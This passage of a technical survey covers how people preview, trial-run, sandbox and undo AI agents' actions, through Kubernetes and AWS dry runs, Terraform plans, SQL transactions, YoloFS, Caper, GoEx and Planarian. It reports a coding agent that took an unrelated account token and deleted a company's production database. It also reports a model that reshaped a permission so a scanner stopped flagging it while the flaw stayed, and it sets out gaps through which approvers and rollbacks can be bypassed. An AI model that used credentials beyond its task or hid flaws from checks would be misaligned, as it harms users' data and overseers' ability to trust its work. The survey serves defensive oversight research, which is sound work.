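4. The server checks that the resulting object is valid, and further admission controllers accept or reject it.
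5. The storage layer reports success without saving anything, and the server returns the finished object.

If a step fails, the caller gets the error the real request would have produced. A dry run that tries to create an object with a name already in use returns "AlreadyExists", and one that tries to update a missing object returns "NotFound".

A client-side dry run can't reveal most of this. The Kubernetes developers give the example of custom resources, which are object types that users define. Only the server checks their names, so a bad name passes on the client and fails later. The client also can't predict the finished object when the server merges two lists or an admission controller overwrites a value. Plain `--dry-run` long meant the client version, although the developers found that the server version often matched what people expected. An approver who hears that "the dry run passed"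 should therefore ask whether it ran on the client or the server.

The finished object can be hundreds of lines long, which makes the one important change hard to find. `kubectl diff` compares the live object with the one that the dry run returns and prints only the differences. Its output is the closest equivalent to a Terraform plan and includes edits that the server would add to the agent's own.

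In the permission check in step 1, Kubernetes applies the same authorization to a dry run as to the real request, so a team can't let an agent preview a deletion without also letting it delete. The agent could then make the change for real by removing `--dry-run=server` from the command. One solution is for the harness to hold the credentials and run the preview for the agent.

Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run has no side effects. If the request would reach an admission controller that has side effects and hasn't declared support for dry runs, the server rejects the request, so the approver gets no preview. When a dry run succeeds, the returned object contains some values that will differ in the real run, such as identifiers and timestamps.

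A dry run covers one request at a time. Kubernetes can't submit several objects together as a transaction, so `kubectl` sends separate requests. Suppose an agent proposes to create a namespace, which is a named section of the cluster, and then an application inside it. The dry run of the namespace succeeds but saves nothing. The dry run of the application then fails because the namespace doesn't exist, even though the real requests would succeed in that order. An approver who takes every failed dry run as a sign of a bad action would wrongly block this one.

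Deletions are also harder to preview than changes to settings. In a real deletion, the server first marks the object for removal, and other programs may then clean up before the server removes it. The dry run shows that the server would accept the deletion, but it doesn't start the cleanup.

### What other dry runs report

The term "dry run" can also mean little more than a permission check. Requests to EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, accept a `DryRun` option. According to AWS's *dryRun*, the option checks whether the caller has the required permissions without making the request. EC2 returns an error either way, with the code `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` otherwise.

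Suppose an agent has permission to shut down any of a company's servers and picks the wrong one. The dry run returns `DryRunOperation`, just as it would for the right one, and doesn't show what is running on the server or what depends on it. An approver that took `DryRunOperation` as a sign of safety would be checking only that the agent had permission to shut the server down.

AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* says the code means that the user has permission, so the request would have succeeded. A permission check alone can't show that the request would have succeeded, because the same list includes errors unrelated to permission, such as reusing a request's token for a different request.

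Even within AWS, the dry-run option varies by service. For KMS, which manages encryption keys, AWS documents a dry run that reports incorrect parameters as well as missing permissions. Every dry-run call fails by design, and the caller has to read the error message to find out whether the real call would have worked. A harness that treats all errors alike would misread success as failure. AWS added the option to Kinesis Data Streams, which handles continuous flows of data, on 1 September 2026. *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026), by the consulting firm Classmethod, describes it as a way to check, without reading or writing data, whether a request would succeed.

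| Preview | What happens when it runs | What the approver learns |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | Terraform reads live objects and compares them with the configuration | Which resources Terraform would create, update, replace or destroy, with old and new settings |
| Kubernetes dry run, client | `kubectl` builds the request and doesn't send it | The object that `kubectl` would send |
| Kubernetes dry run, server | The server processes the request without saving it | The finished object, or the reason for a rejection |
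| EC2 `DryRun` | AWS checks permissions | Whether the caller has permission |
| KMS `DryRun` | AWS checks permissions and parameters | Whether the call would succeed, and a reason if not |
| Kinesis `DryRun` | AWS checks the request without touching the data | Whether the request would succeed |

Only the Terraform plan would show the lost customer database as a deletion. Kubernetes' server-side dry run can show unexpected changes to an object's settings, while the AWS options mostly show whether an action can happen. Because these results differ so much in value as evidence, an approval system needs a separate rule for each tool, based on what that tool reports, rather than one rule that accepts any "successful dry run".

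### The case for approving agents on plans

HashiCorp argues that infrastructure agents should work under the same controls as human engineers. Agents write configurations quickly, so checking and approving them now takes up a larger share of the total time. In response, HashiCorp says that the agent can propose but should not decide.

In HashiCorp's arrangement, the agent edits the configuration on a separate branch, and a person approves the merge into the main version. The merge starts a run in HCP Terraform, which computes a plan, estimates the cost and checks the plan against the organization's policies. A failed mandatory policy stops the run, while a failed advisory policy only produces a warning. Terraform changes the real systems after these checks and any required approval. The agent can't skip a mandatory policy unless somebody has given it permission to override or edit policies.

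Checking the plan against a fixed rule has advantages over asking a model to judge the agent's text. Terraform computes the plan from the configuration and the live systems, so the agent can't change it by giving a reassuring explanation. A fixed rule gives the same result each time for the same plan, and an engineer can read the rule to see why a plan failed. The agent may also check its own work, but HashiCorp doesn't count this as a control, because a confident agent can produce a wrong change that passes its own tests.

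Teams that already use Terraform can also get a plan with little extra work or expense, whereas a trial run of the same change might require a second copy of the company's servers and databases.

HashiCorp sells HCP Terraform, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this arrangement. Its account includes no measurements of how many harmful changes the policies caught or how many harmless ones they blocked. HashiCorp does acknowledge that the controls are only as strong as the boundaries teams set.

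The arrangement also relies heavily on restricting the agent's access. Each run gets temporary credentials that expire when it ends, and the agent never holds them. This is essential because an agent with its own AWS credentials could delete a database directly through AWS, and no plan would list the deletion. HashiCorp also confines each agent to one workspace to limit the damage from a change that passes every check. A team that adopted plan reviews without these restrictions would get much less protection.

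A policy checks the plan against the organization's rules, not the user's request, so a rule against deletions would also block a deletion the user had asked for. If the rules aren't enough to judge the plan, a person or a model could compare it with the request, using the plan's list of changes as well as the agent's text.

Reviewing plans works much better for agents that manage infrastructure than for agents that do general work on a computer, because most actions outside infrastructure management have no plan to review. Even a Terraform configuration can call scripts whose external effects the plan doesn't list.

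### What a successful plan proves

If `terraform plan` finishes without an error, Terraform could read the configuration and compute a list of changes. Those changes may still be unsafe or different from what the user wanted. For example, the encryption change from the start of this section would produce a plan without an error.

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write configurations for 17 AWS tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks, with 510 attempts per model. In total, 2,132 configurations passed Terraform's basic validity check, but Terraform could compute a plan for only 1,719 of them.

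The researchers also ran Checkov, a scanner that tests configurations against security rules, such as those on encryption, access and logging. Terraform could plan 82% of the valid configurations from WizardCoder-33B, but none passed Checkov. Claude Opus 4 did best on security, but while Terraform could plan 89% of its valid configurations, only 23% passed Checkov, even when the prompt spelled out the checks. A configuration failed if it missed a single check, so many may have had only minor faults. The models are also no longer the newest. Still, the results give an approver little reason to treat a successful plan as evidence of security.

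A failed plan is also weak evidence of danger. Of the 413 planning failures that Vargas and colleagues recorded, 346 occurred because the configuration declared a variable without giving it a value. The agent can usually fix this mistake on its next attempt, and the failed plan has changed nothing.

A repair may pass a scanner and produce a plan but still leave the security flaw in place. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) asked three models to repair flaws that Checkov had found. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, their main model, the original warning disappeared in 83.3% of 96 repairs, but Terraform could produce a plan for only 39.6%. Among the repairs to real-world configurations, 14 allowed a comparison of the plans before and after the repair. Human reviewers concluded that 10 of these had removed the warning but not the flaw.

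In one recurring case, a permission applied to every resource when it should have applied to a few. The model rearranged the permission so that Checkov's test no longer matched it. The warning went away and the plan ran, but the permission was as broad as before.

Fourteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the models are older and had a single attempt each. Alsaid and colleagues also computed the plans with made-up credentials and no contact with a live cloud, so the plans couldn't reflect existing systems. But the failure doesn't depend on those details. A plan lists changes, and Terraform hides unchanged settings. If an agent claims to have fixed a flaw but hasn't changed the setting that causes it, the approver may see a short, harmless-looking plan that doesn't show the flaw.

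## Judging an action by running it and holding back the result

Suppose a customer asks in support ticket 901 to close an account, and an employee passes the request to an agent that can use the company's database. The agent proposes this statement in SQL, the language most databases use:

```
UPDATE customers
SET status = 'closed'
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM tickets WHERE number = 901);
```

The statement closes every account, though it looks as if it would close only the account of the customer on ticket 901. The `tickets` table has no column named `id` and keeps the customer's number in `customer_id`. SQL lets the inner query use columns from the outer table, so the database doesn't report an error and interprets `id` as the `id` in `customers`. The condition then compares each customer's `id` with itself, so every customer matches.

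An approver would have to know the columns of both tables to see this in the text. Running the statement inside a transaction makes the mistake obvious:

```
BEGIN;

UPDATE customers
SET status = 'closed'
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM tickets WHERE number = 901);

-- the database reports: UPDATE 48210

ROLLBACK;
```

`BEGIN` opens the transaction. The database carries out the update and reports 48,210 changed rows, although the request was about one customer. `ROLLBACK` discards the changes, and other users never see them. The agent can then correct the inner query to `SELECT customer_id` so that the update changes one row, and the approver can let the agent finish the transaction with `COMMIT`.

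While the transaction is open, the approver can look up the changed row and compare the name with the ticket, since a row count of one doesn't prove that the agent chose the right customer.

### The case for running the action

Plans and forecasts are both predictions. In a trial run, the command has already acted, so the approver can look at the result.

A trial run also works with programs that have no dry-run mode, like a cleanup script, a compiled deployment tool or a program the agent wrote a minute ago. Something underneath the program, such as a database, a filesystem or a container, has to be able to hold its changes and discard them. This is a much weaker requirement than a built-in dry-run mode, but a sent email or a payment still can't be discarded.

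In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, `EXPLAIN` predicts how the database would carry out a statement and how many rows each step would handle. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` executes the statement and prints the actual counts beside the estimates. PostgreSQL's manual suggests putting the command between `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK` to analyze an update without changing any tables. In *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, a discussion among PostgreSQL's developers, Tom Lane described this as something people already do by hand.

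Without the surrounding transaction, `EXPLAIN ANALYZE UPDATE` changes the data permanently. A harness that treated every command beginning with `EXPLAIN` as read-only would therefore let an agent update a table without approval. The output is also easy to misread. In the manual's example, which updates 100 rows, the line for the update shows zero rows, and the 100 appears on the next line, beside the step that finds the rows.

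### What a database rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores the rows but not everything else in the database. Many tables number their rows with a sequence, a counter that supplies the next free number. PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* explains that the database doesn't reuse these numbers after a rollback, because doing so would make other transactions wait. If a trial run creates invoices 501 to 503 and the approver refuses, the next real invoice will be number 504. This rarely matters unless the company needs invoice numbers without gaps.

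Setting a counter directly is more dangerous. The function `setval` takes effect immediately for all users, and a rollback doesn't undo it. If an agent resets a counter to 1 during a trial run, the counter stays reset after the rollback, and new rows may then clash with existing ones.

A trial run can also miss problems that would appear only at the commit. PostgreSQL can postpone some checks until the end of a transaction, such as a check that every order belongs to an existing customer. If the harness rolls back first, those checks never run, and the approver may approve a change that will fail to commit.

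In some databases, a statement can end the transaction by itself. Consider this trial run in MySQL:

```
START TRANSACTION;
UPDATE customers SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 4182;
TRUNCATE TABLE old_orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

`TRUNCATE TABLE` empties a table. According to MySQL's manual, it commits the open transaction before it runs and, like most statements of its kind, commits again afterwards. A later `ROLLBACK` therefore can't undo either the closed account or the emptied table. `ALTER TABLE`, `DROP TABLE`, `CREATE INDEX` and changes to users' permissions behave the same way. MariaDB's *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit* describes similar behavior in a related database.

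`START TRANSACTION` is itself on MySQL's list, because MySQL can't nest one transaction inside another. If the harness opens a transaction and the agent's SQL contains its own `START TRANSACTION`, everything the agent changed before that line becomes permanent, although the harness still treats it as provisional. The agent's SQL could also include `COMMIT`. A harness therefore has to check the text for these statements before the trial run. This is a form of text-based approval, but it is much easier than judging harm because the manual lists the statements to look for.

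### Locks while the approver decides

An open transaction can block other people's work. An update locks the rows it changes, and another transaction that needs a conflicting lock has to wait until the first one ends. In the example, the agent's update would lock all 48,210 customer records, so nobody else could change any of them until the approver decided. Some statements, such as `TRUNCATE`, take an exclusive lock on the whole table, according to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*.

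PostgreSQL's manual calls it a bad idea to hold a transaction open while waiting for user input. Lane likewise warned a developer on a mailing list against holding locks while a person "drinks coffee, goes out to lunch, or whatever". On a quiet database, it may be tolerable to wait a few seconds for a model's approval, but not to wait for a person who might not see the request until the afternoon.

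When a human has to approve the action, the harness can record which rows changed, roll back immediately and run the statement again after approval. Rolling back releases the locks, but it loses part of the benefit of a trial run, because the state that the approver saw no longer exists. The harness could recover some of that benefit by committing the second run only if it changes the same rows in the same way.

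### Transactions for ordinary programs

Most of a coding agent's commands change files, and operating systems don't normally offer a way to undo those changes. Researchers have been trying to add one for about twenty years. According to Zhong and colleagues, TxOS (2009) let an application group several requests to the operating system so that either all of them took effect or none did. Solitude (2008) confined untrusted applications to their own copies of any files they changed.

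Wu and colleagues also cite work from 2005 on speculative execution in a distributed file system. In speculative execution, a computer continues on a guess and discards the work if the guess is wrong. The computer can eventually check the guess, so it can decide automatically whether to keep the work. It can't check in this way whether a user wanted `src/` deleted, so a trial run of an agent's command needs an approver to make that decision.

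### Staging a whole session in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues presented the filesystem YoloFS at SOSP 2026, a conference on operating systems. A filesystem is the part of an operating system through which programs read and write files. YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary filesystem, and every file operation passes through it, whichever program makes the request.

YoloFS covers the whole disk because agents often do damage outside the project folder. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 207 public reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, and found that 42% of those with a known scope involved files outside that folder. Git, the most common version control system, would miss those files and any project files the user had told it to ignore. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git/`, which the agent can delete. In workspace A, `make clean` deletes it.

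When a command changes an existing file, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and applies the change to the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks its path as absent and leaves the real file in place. The agent sees the disk as if its changes had been made. After `make clean` in workspace A, the agent would find `src/` and `.git/` missing, but both would still be on the real disk.

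After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, renamed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them later and the agent can restore them if returning was a mistake.

Staging can't undo a read, because an agent that has seen a password can't unsee it. YoloFS handles this with permissions for individual paths:

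| Policy | What happens when a command uses the path |
|---|---|
| `allow` | YoloFS permits reading and writing |
| `read-only` | YoloFS permits reading and refuses writing |
| `write-ask` | YoloFS permits reading and asks the user before writing |
| `ask` | YoloFS asks the user |
| `deny` | YoloFS refuses |

When a command tries to access a path that needs the user's approval, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the name of the program. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can also save the answer as a rule for that path, which then applies to any command. The agent can't change these rules or approve its own requests.

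Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs `cargo build` to compile a project, unaware that one of its libraries is malicious. The library's build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which can give access to other computers. By default, YoloFS asks the user before a command uses the home directory, and the user refuses. Any file changes the script makes go into the staging area. After the command, the agent sees the refused read and those changes, returns to the earlier snapshot and tries a different library.

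At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them, which the agent can't do. In a sample review, the agent's command contained only the name of a script. The script added an attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine, deleted a security log, and moved itself to `~/.bashrc`, a file that runs when the user opens a shell.

YoloFS lets the agent run one command after another without approval, except when a path needs permission. The agent judges the effects of its own commands as it works, and the user judges their combined effect at the end. The user is interrupted less often, but the agent may build an hour of work on an early mistake it didn't recognize. If the user then discards the session, they also lose the good work in it.

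### Checking each command in Caper

Caper requires a decision after every shell command and gives that decision to a separate model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this arrangement left less harm than showing the effects only to the agent. A command goes through the following steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network access and has limits on its memory and number of processes.
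2. Caper runs the command in the container under `strace`, a Linux tool that records a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a connection. It holds the command's output back from the agent.
3. Caper compares the workspace before and after the command and condenses the recording into an effects report.
4. The approver, a language model, receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the effects report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a confidence score and a short reason.
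5. If the approver allows the command, Caper deletes the snapshot, keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If the approver blocks it, Caper removes the changed container, starts a new one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Holding back the output protects secrets. If a blocked command printed a password, the agent never receives it.

The approver's instructions tell it to consider several matters separately, including the scope of the user's request, access to passwords and keys, changes to security controls, and anything the command has set up to run later, such as a script that will start at the next commit. The instructions also warn it not to treat the absence of an observed effect as proof of safety. After a block, Caper tells the agent to find a safer method instead of repeating the same operation in a different form.

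Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Caper's approver also receives shortened outputs from the agent's earlier tool calls. These may contain planted instructions, so the approver is told to treat all this material as evidence and not to follow any commands in it.

Caper's rollback restores the container's files but not the programs that were running in it. If the agent had started a test server earlier, blocking a later action would presumably stop the server, and the agent would have to notice and restart it. Caper also leaves the harness to handle file edits made through the agent's editing tool.

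### What the effects report keeps and drops

A full recording is a poor basis for a decision. Even a short command makes thousands of small requests as it loads libraries and looks up language settings, and the few that matter are hard to find among them. Caper sorts the recording as follows:

| What the recording contains | What the effects report contains |
|---|---|
| A lasting change to a file | The path and type of change, with the changed lines if it is a small text file |
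| An attempt to connect to another computer | The destination, the process responsible, the files it had read and whether it connected |
| Output that the user would see | The amount of output and the files that the process had read beforehand |
| A successful read of a password file or private key | The read, even if nothing else followed |
| Library loading, language settings and checks of file details | Nothing |
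| Repeated use of the same file | One combined entry |
| Requests that the shell and `strace` always make | Nothing, because Caper subtracts them |

Caper also withholds the value of anything in the output that looks like an access token, and reports only the type of secret. It aims for a report of 4 KiB, with a limit of 8 KiB. To keep to that size, it first groups by folder the files that a process read, then replaces them with counts, and finally summarizes the file changes. The report always includes how many events Caper left out and whether the command finished, so the approver can tell when it is incomplete.

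In the tests on SABER, a set of coding tasks with hidden dangers, the median report was 0.9 KB and the median recording was 62.5 KB. Only one report in twenty was larger than 2.6 KB.

Wu and colleagues show the report for `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script whose name suggests it checks a project's dependencies. The script read `.env`, printed 165 bytes and tried to contact three addresses, but the attempts failed because the container had no network. No files changed. The report was 3.4 KB, and the recording was 165 KB. The approver blocked the command because checking dependencies doesn't require reading a password file and contacting outside computers.

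The report doesn't prove that the script was sending passwords. Caper links a file to an output or network connection if the same process read the file first, and it labels the link that way. A harmless program that reads its settings from `.env` and then checks for updates would produce a similar report. All the connection attempts here used port 53, which computers use to look up a server's address from its name, so the script was probably still looking up its destination. The sample report doesn't name that server.

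The level at which a system observes an action also determines what the approver can learn. Wu and colleagues describe a command, `make migrate`, that secretly dropped three tables from a database. Caper observes files, so its report showed one file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver correctly took this as a sign of lost data. But the hidden code had also run `VACUUM`, which returns unused space to the disk. Without that step, database files often stay the same size after a deletion, so the report might have shown only that the file had changed. A trial run inside the database could have listed the missing tables.

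A system that observes only the database would have the opposite problem, since it would miss a password file that the same command read. An agent that works with files and databases may need both kinds of trial run.

### What a trial run costs

In Wu and colleagues' tests, Caper's sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and one and a half seconds to a blocked one. The table gives each step's median time in milliseconds.

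| Step | Allowed command | Blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| Take the snapshot | 347 | 347 |
| Scan the workspace before and after | 134 | 134 |
| Record the command with `strace` | 14 | 14 |
| Delete the snapshot | 15 | – |
| Restore the snapshot | – | 972 |
| Approximate total | 510 | 1,467 |

Observing the command takes little time, and most of the sandbox's time goes into being able to undo it. The approver takes longer than the sandbox. Its median decision took 3.2 seconds with an effects report and 3.3 seconds without one. The difference was larger at the 95th percentile, where decisions took 6.4 seconds with the report and 11.4 seconds without it. Perhaps the model spends less time reasoning about what a command might do when it can read what the command did.

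The evidence also adds little to model costs. A SABER task cost $0.006 with no approver, $0.017 with Caper's approver but no report, and $0.019 with Caper. Most of the increase comes from having a capable model check about ten commands per task. A team that already pays for such an approver would pay about a tenth more for the evidence. The agent in these tests was an inexpensive model, and with a more expensive one the approver would make up a smaller share of the total.

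YoloFS adds even less delay because it doesn't consult a model. Reading and writing a large staged file was at most 2% slower than on Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. Zhong and colleagues also repeated a programmer's work on the Linux kernel, including several rebuilds. YoloFS kept pace with Ext4 until the end, when it took another 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. How much of the user's time it takes is harder to measure, since nobody can carefully review a list that long.

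Caper's figures come from test projects, and some of its overhead would probably be higher in ordinary use. Scanning the workspace should take longer in a repository with a million files. A team would also have to put the project, its tools and any databases into a container before Caper could hold back their changes.

Trial runs are also slow to reveal mistakes in long commands. If a data conversion takes an hour, a plan might reveal a mistake in seconds, whereas a trial run has to go through the conversion first. Caper keeps the result of an approved conversion, so almost no time is lost, but blocking one wastes the whole hour, and the agent's corrected version may take another.

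## Limiting and undoing actions instead of previewing them

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume and creating a new one. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a `volumeDelete` request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

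Railway deleted the volume immediately, without a preview or a request for confirmation. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, reported that the call had also deleted all the volume's backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

A preview might have prevented this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab drew two other lessons, that a token should allow only what the task requires and that users should be able to undo destructive actions. Both measures would help even if nobody looked at the request before it ran.

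### The case against relying on previews

An agent that can send web requests can use many online services that have no dry run. Where a service does have a preview, it may cover only one way of making changes. Railway's dashboard collects a user's changes, such as removing a database, in a list for review before they take effect. The PocketOS agent bypassed that list by calling Railway's API, the interface for programs.

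Previews also leave things out. A Terraform plan that would delete a database, for example, doesn't show how many records the database holds. And even an approver with all the relevant information will sometimes approve a harmful action. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and the approver misses 17% of those, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's small sample. A harmful action then gets through about every 12 days. A better approver would make this rarer, but a team that uses agents for years should expect some harmful actions to run. The damage then depends on what the agent is able to do. If its token doesn't allow it to delete a database, the deletion will fail even when the approver mistakenly allows it.

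Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such losses tool failures rather than agent failures. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database software. For years, when a database no longer matched its recorded history, Prisma's tool warned that it needed to reset the database and that all data would be lost. The user could go ahead by typing `y`. The warning accurately previewed the most important effect, but Prisma didn't consider it enough. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* argues for a system in which nobody can start the catastrophic action, rather than a better warning.

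Prisma's tool now blocks its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, unless a person explicitly consents. The block covers only commands run through Prisma, so an agent with the database password could presumably still delete tables with another program.

### Limits that might have saved the PocketOS database

Railway issues tokens for an entire account, one workspace, or one project, and a project token can be restricted to a single environment, such as staging. The agent found an account token, the broadest kind. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

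A staging token would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would not have accepted it for the production volume. But a project token limits where an agent can act more than what it can do there. If PocketOS had made a production token for managing domains, an agent that found it could probably still have deleted the production volume.

A narrow token also does little good if the agent can find a broader one. PocketOS hadn't given the agent the account token for this task, but the agent found it on the user's machine. A team therefore has to consider every credential the agent can read, including old ones in forgotten files. Separate accounts for testing and production help, since even a broad token for the testing account doesn't work in the production account.

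Deletion protection limits the damage when an agent has permission to delete something. A service can block deletion until somebody removes a lock, or it can delay erasing the data. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay, and Railway has since extended it to the API. A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed quickly because its customers couldn't work. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the data would be gone by Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone had looked for it.

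Backups can fill that gap if the action that destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. Techzine reported that PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as the database and that the most recent remaining restore point was months old. A copy in another account, with credentials the agent couldn't reach, would have survived.

| Measure | Probable result at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| A token for staging only | Railway would have refused the request |
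| A 48-hour delay on API deletions | PocketOS could have canceled the deletion |
| Recent backups in a separate account | PocketOS could have restored the data itself |
| A preview before the request | An approver could have seen that the volume was in production and had backups attached |

The missing preview was therefore only one of several causes. An approver who read only the text of the request might have stopped it without a preview, because the name `volumeDelete` is clear enough. But approval, with or without a preview, requires the harness to hold the request until somebody has checked it.

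PocketOS got its data back. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the last few months of data, but its article doesn't mention Railway's recovery and probably describes the situation before it.

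PocketOS had little reason to count on this recovery. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told them that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for all customers, but he doesn't say whether it used them here. A customer who wants to rely on undo needs a documented procedure for it, preferably one they have tried.

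### Compensating for a completed action

Services often cannot return to an earlier state, but they may offer an action that offsets the original action, such as a refund for a payment. Programmers call this a compensating action.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a systematic way to use such actions in databases. Long transactions hold resources and delay shorter ones, as does a trial run left open while a person decides. A saga divides a long transaction into shorter ones that commit separately. The database system guarantees that it will either finish all of them or run compensating transactions for the ones it completed.

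An online shop's order could work this way:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the last bicycle | Release the bicycle |
| 2 | Charge the customer's card | Refund the charge |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the courier |

If the shop can't book a courier, it refunds the charge and then releases the bicycle. This doesn't quite restore the earlier state. Another customer may have seen that the bicycle was sold out and bought one elsewhere, and the first customer's bank statement will show both a charge and a refund.

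In this example, the system starts compensating when the booking fails. An agent's mistake often causes no such failure. If the agent orders the wrong bicycle, every step succeeds, and the shop compensates only after somebody notices.

### GoEx

GoEx, a system by Patil and colleagues, supports undoing actions on web services, databases and files. For a web service, it first looks in a table for a known way to reverse the action. If there isn't one, it has a language model write one, and afterward records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues say this allows the model to be wrong "at most once", although even one error may be unacceptable in a production database. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know how to reverse.

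The way to undo an action can depend on the action's details. For example, deleting one Slack message doesn't undo an action that sent five.

For databases, GoEx offers two methods. It can leave the transaction open until the user decides, as in a trial run, or it can make the change right away and have a language model write a reverse operation. The second method lets other people continue to use the database, but the reversal may be wrong.

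GoEx tests such a reversal in a container. Copying the whole database would take a lot of resources, so the language model writes a small imitation for the test. An imitation can miss what makes the real data hard to restore. In the earlier example, an agent mistakenly closed all 48,210 customer accounts. A model might propose to reverse this by setting every account to "active". If every account in the imitation began as active, the test would pass. In the real database, the reversal would also activate accounts that the company had already suspended or closed before the mistake.

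When an action can't be reversed, GoEx limits the agent's credentials. It looks for the name of a service in the user's request and supplies only the key for that service, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank. The check is a simple text match, so a request that says "don't post this on Slack" would presumably release the Slack key too.

Patil and colleagues present GoEx as a first step and don't report how often its reversals succeeded.

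### Restoring files, programs and remote data together

Undoing an agent's work in only one place can create a new problem. If an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a report about the corrections, deleting the report leaves the corrections in place with no explanation. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that undoes the changes in both places.

Unlike Caper, Planarian saves the running programs in the agent's sandbox as well as the files. For remote services, it puts a proxy between the agent and the service. The proxy logs how to undo each request and blocks any request it can't undo. A rollback works through the log in reverse order.

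The prototype can undo changes to SQL databases. When the agent changes some rows, the proxy carries out three operations in one transaction:

1. It copies the affected rows as they are.
2. It runs the agent's statement.
3. It records which rows the statement changed or added.

With these records, Planarian can restore changed or deleted rows and remove new ones. For the closed accounts, it would have each customer's previous status, so it wouldn't need a model to guess it.

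This works if nobody else changes the same data in the meantime, which Guo and colleagues state as an assumption. In a shared database, an employee might correct a customer's address an hour after the agent closed the account. Restoring the old row could then erase the correction. If a mistake goes unnoticed for longer, undoing it can erase more valid changes.

Planarian adds little delay. Guo and colleagues found that it added about 1% to the time taken by nine system administration tasks, less than 3% for 16 software operations tasks, and 3% for 50 database tasks. They replayed recorded sessions and rolled them back, so these figures measure the time added by being able to undo actions. The tests didn't measure whether a user or an agent would have recognized a mistake.

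In another of their tests, which used video games, the agent itself decided when to go back. An agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't in a version of Mario, and 1.4 times as much in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of the gain may have come from the snapshots changing the games' timing, since an agent with snapshots but no rollback also did better than one with neither. Losing a life is also an unusually clear sign that something went wrong, whereas an agent that closes the wrong customer's account may see only a message that the update succeeded.

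### What supporters of previews reply

Some harm is permanent. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't take back customer records that somebody has already copied. Vanlightly adds in *Remediation* that even an agent that only gathers information can cause damage, because people and other programs may act on its wrong conclusions. Correcting the agent's report doesn't reverse those actions.

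A team may also discover too late that it has no backups or way to undo an agent's actions. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that is said to have wiped a finished season from a production server. The report is unconfirmed, but a team could easily give an agent access to a server before checking that it can restore the contents.

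Wu and colleagues object that GoEx relies on a person to validate an action after it has run. This delay may not matter much for a local file, but the recipient of a payment or message may already have acted on it.

Limits also can't ensure that a permitted action is the right one. An agent that handles support tickets needs permission to close accounts, and its credentials don't indicate which customer wrote ticket 901. A cap of ten accounts per request would have stopped the agent from closing all 48,210, but not from closing the wrong one. Tighter limits eventually interfere with the agent's work. Patil and colleagues note that withholding every credential would make an agent safe but less useful.

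Patil and colleagues compare checking an action's result afterward to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accept that for an audit report it may be preferable to check the process. They also ask online services to offer dry runs that show the user the result of an agent's action for approval before committing it. GoEx can't undo an email or a payment, but a dry run would let the user check the recipient and any amount before it is sent.

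## Whether seeing effects leads to better approval decisions

An approver that blocks every command lets no harmful ones through, but it also stops the agent from doing any work, so a test of approvers has to count false blocks as well as harm. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites agent monitors that caught most attacks but also raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether previews help. They compared Caper, in which a separate model judges each shell command after a trial run, with six other systems. They then varied what Caper's approver could see. This second test gives better evidence about previews because the rest of the system stayed the same.

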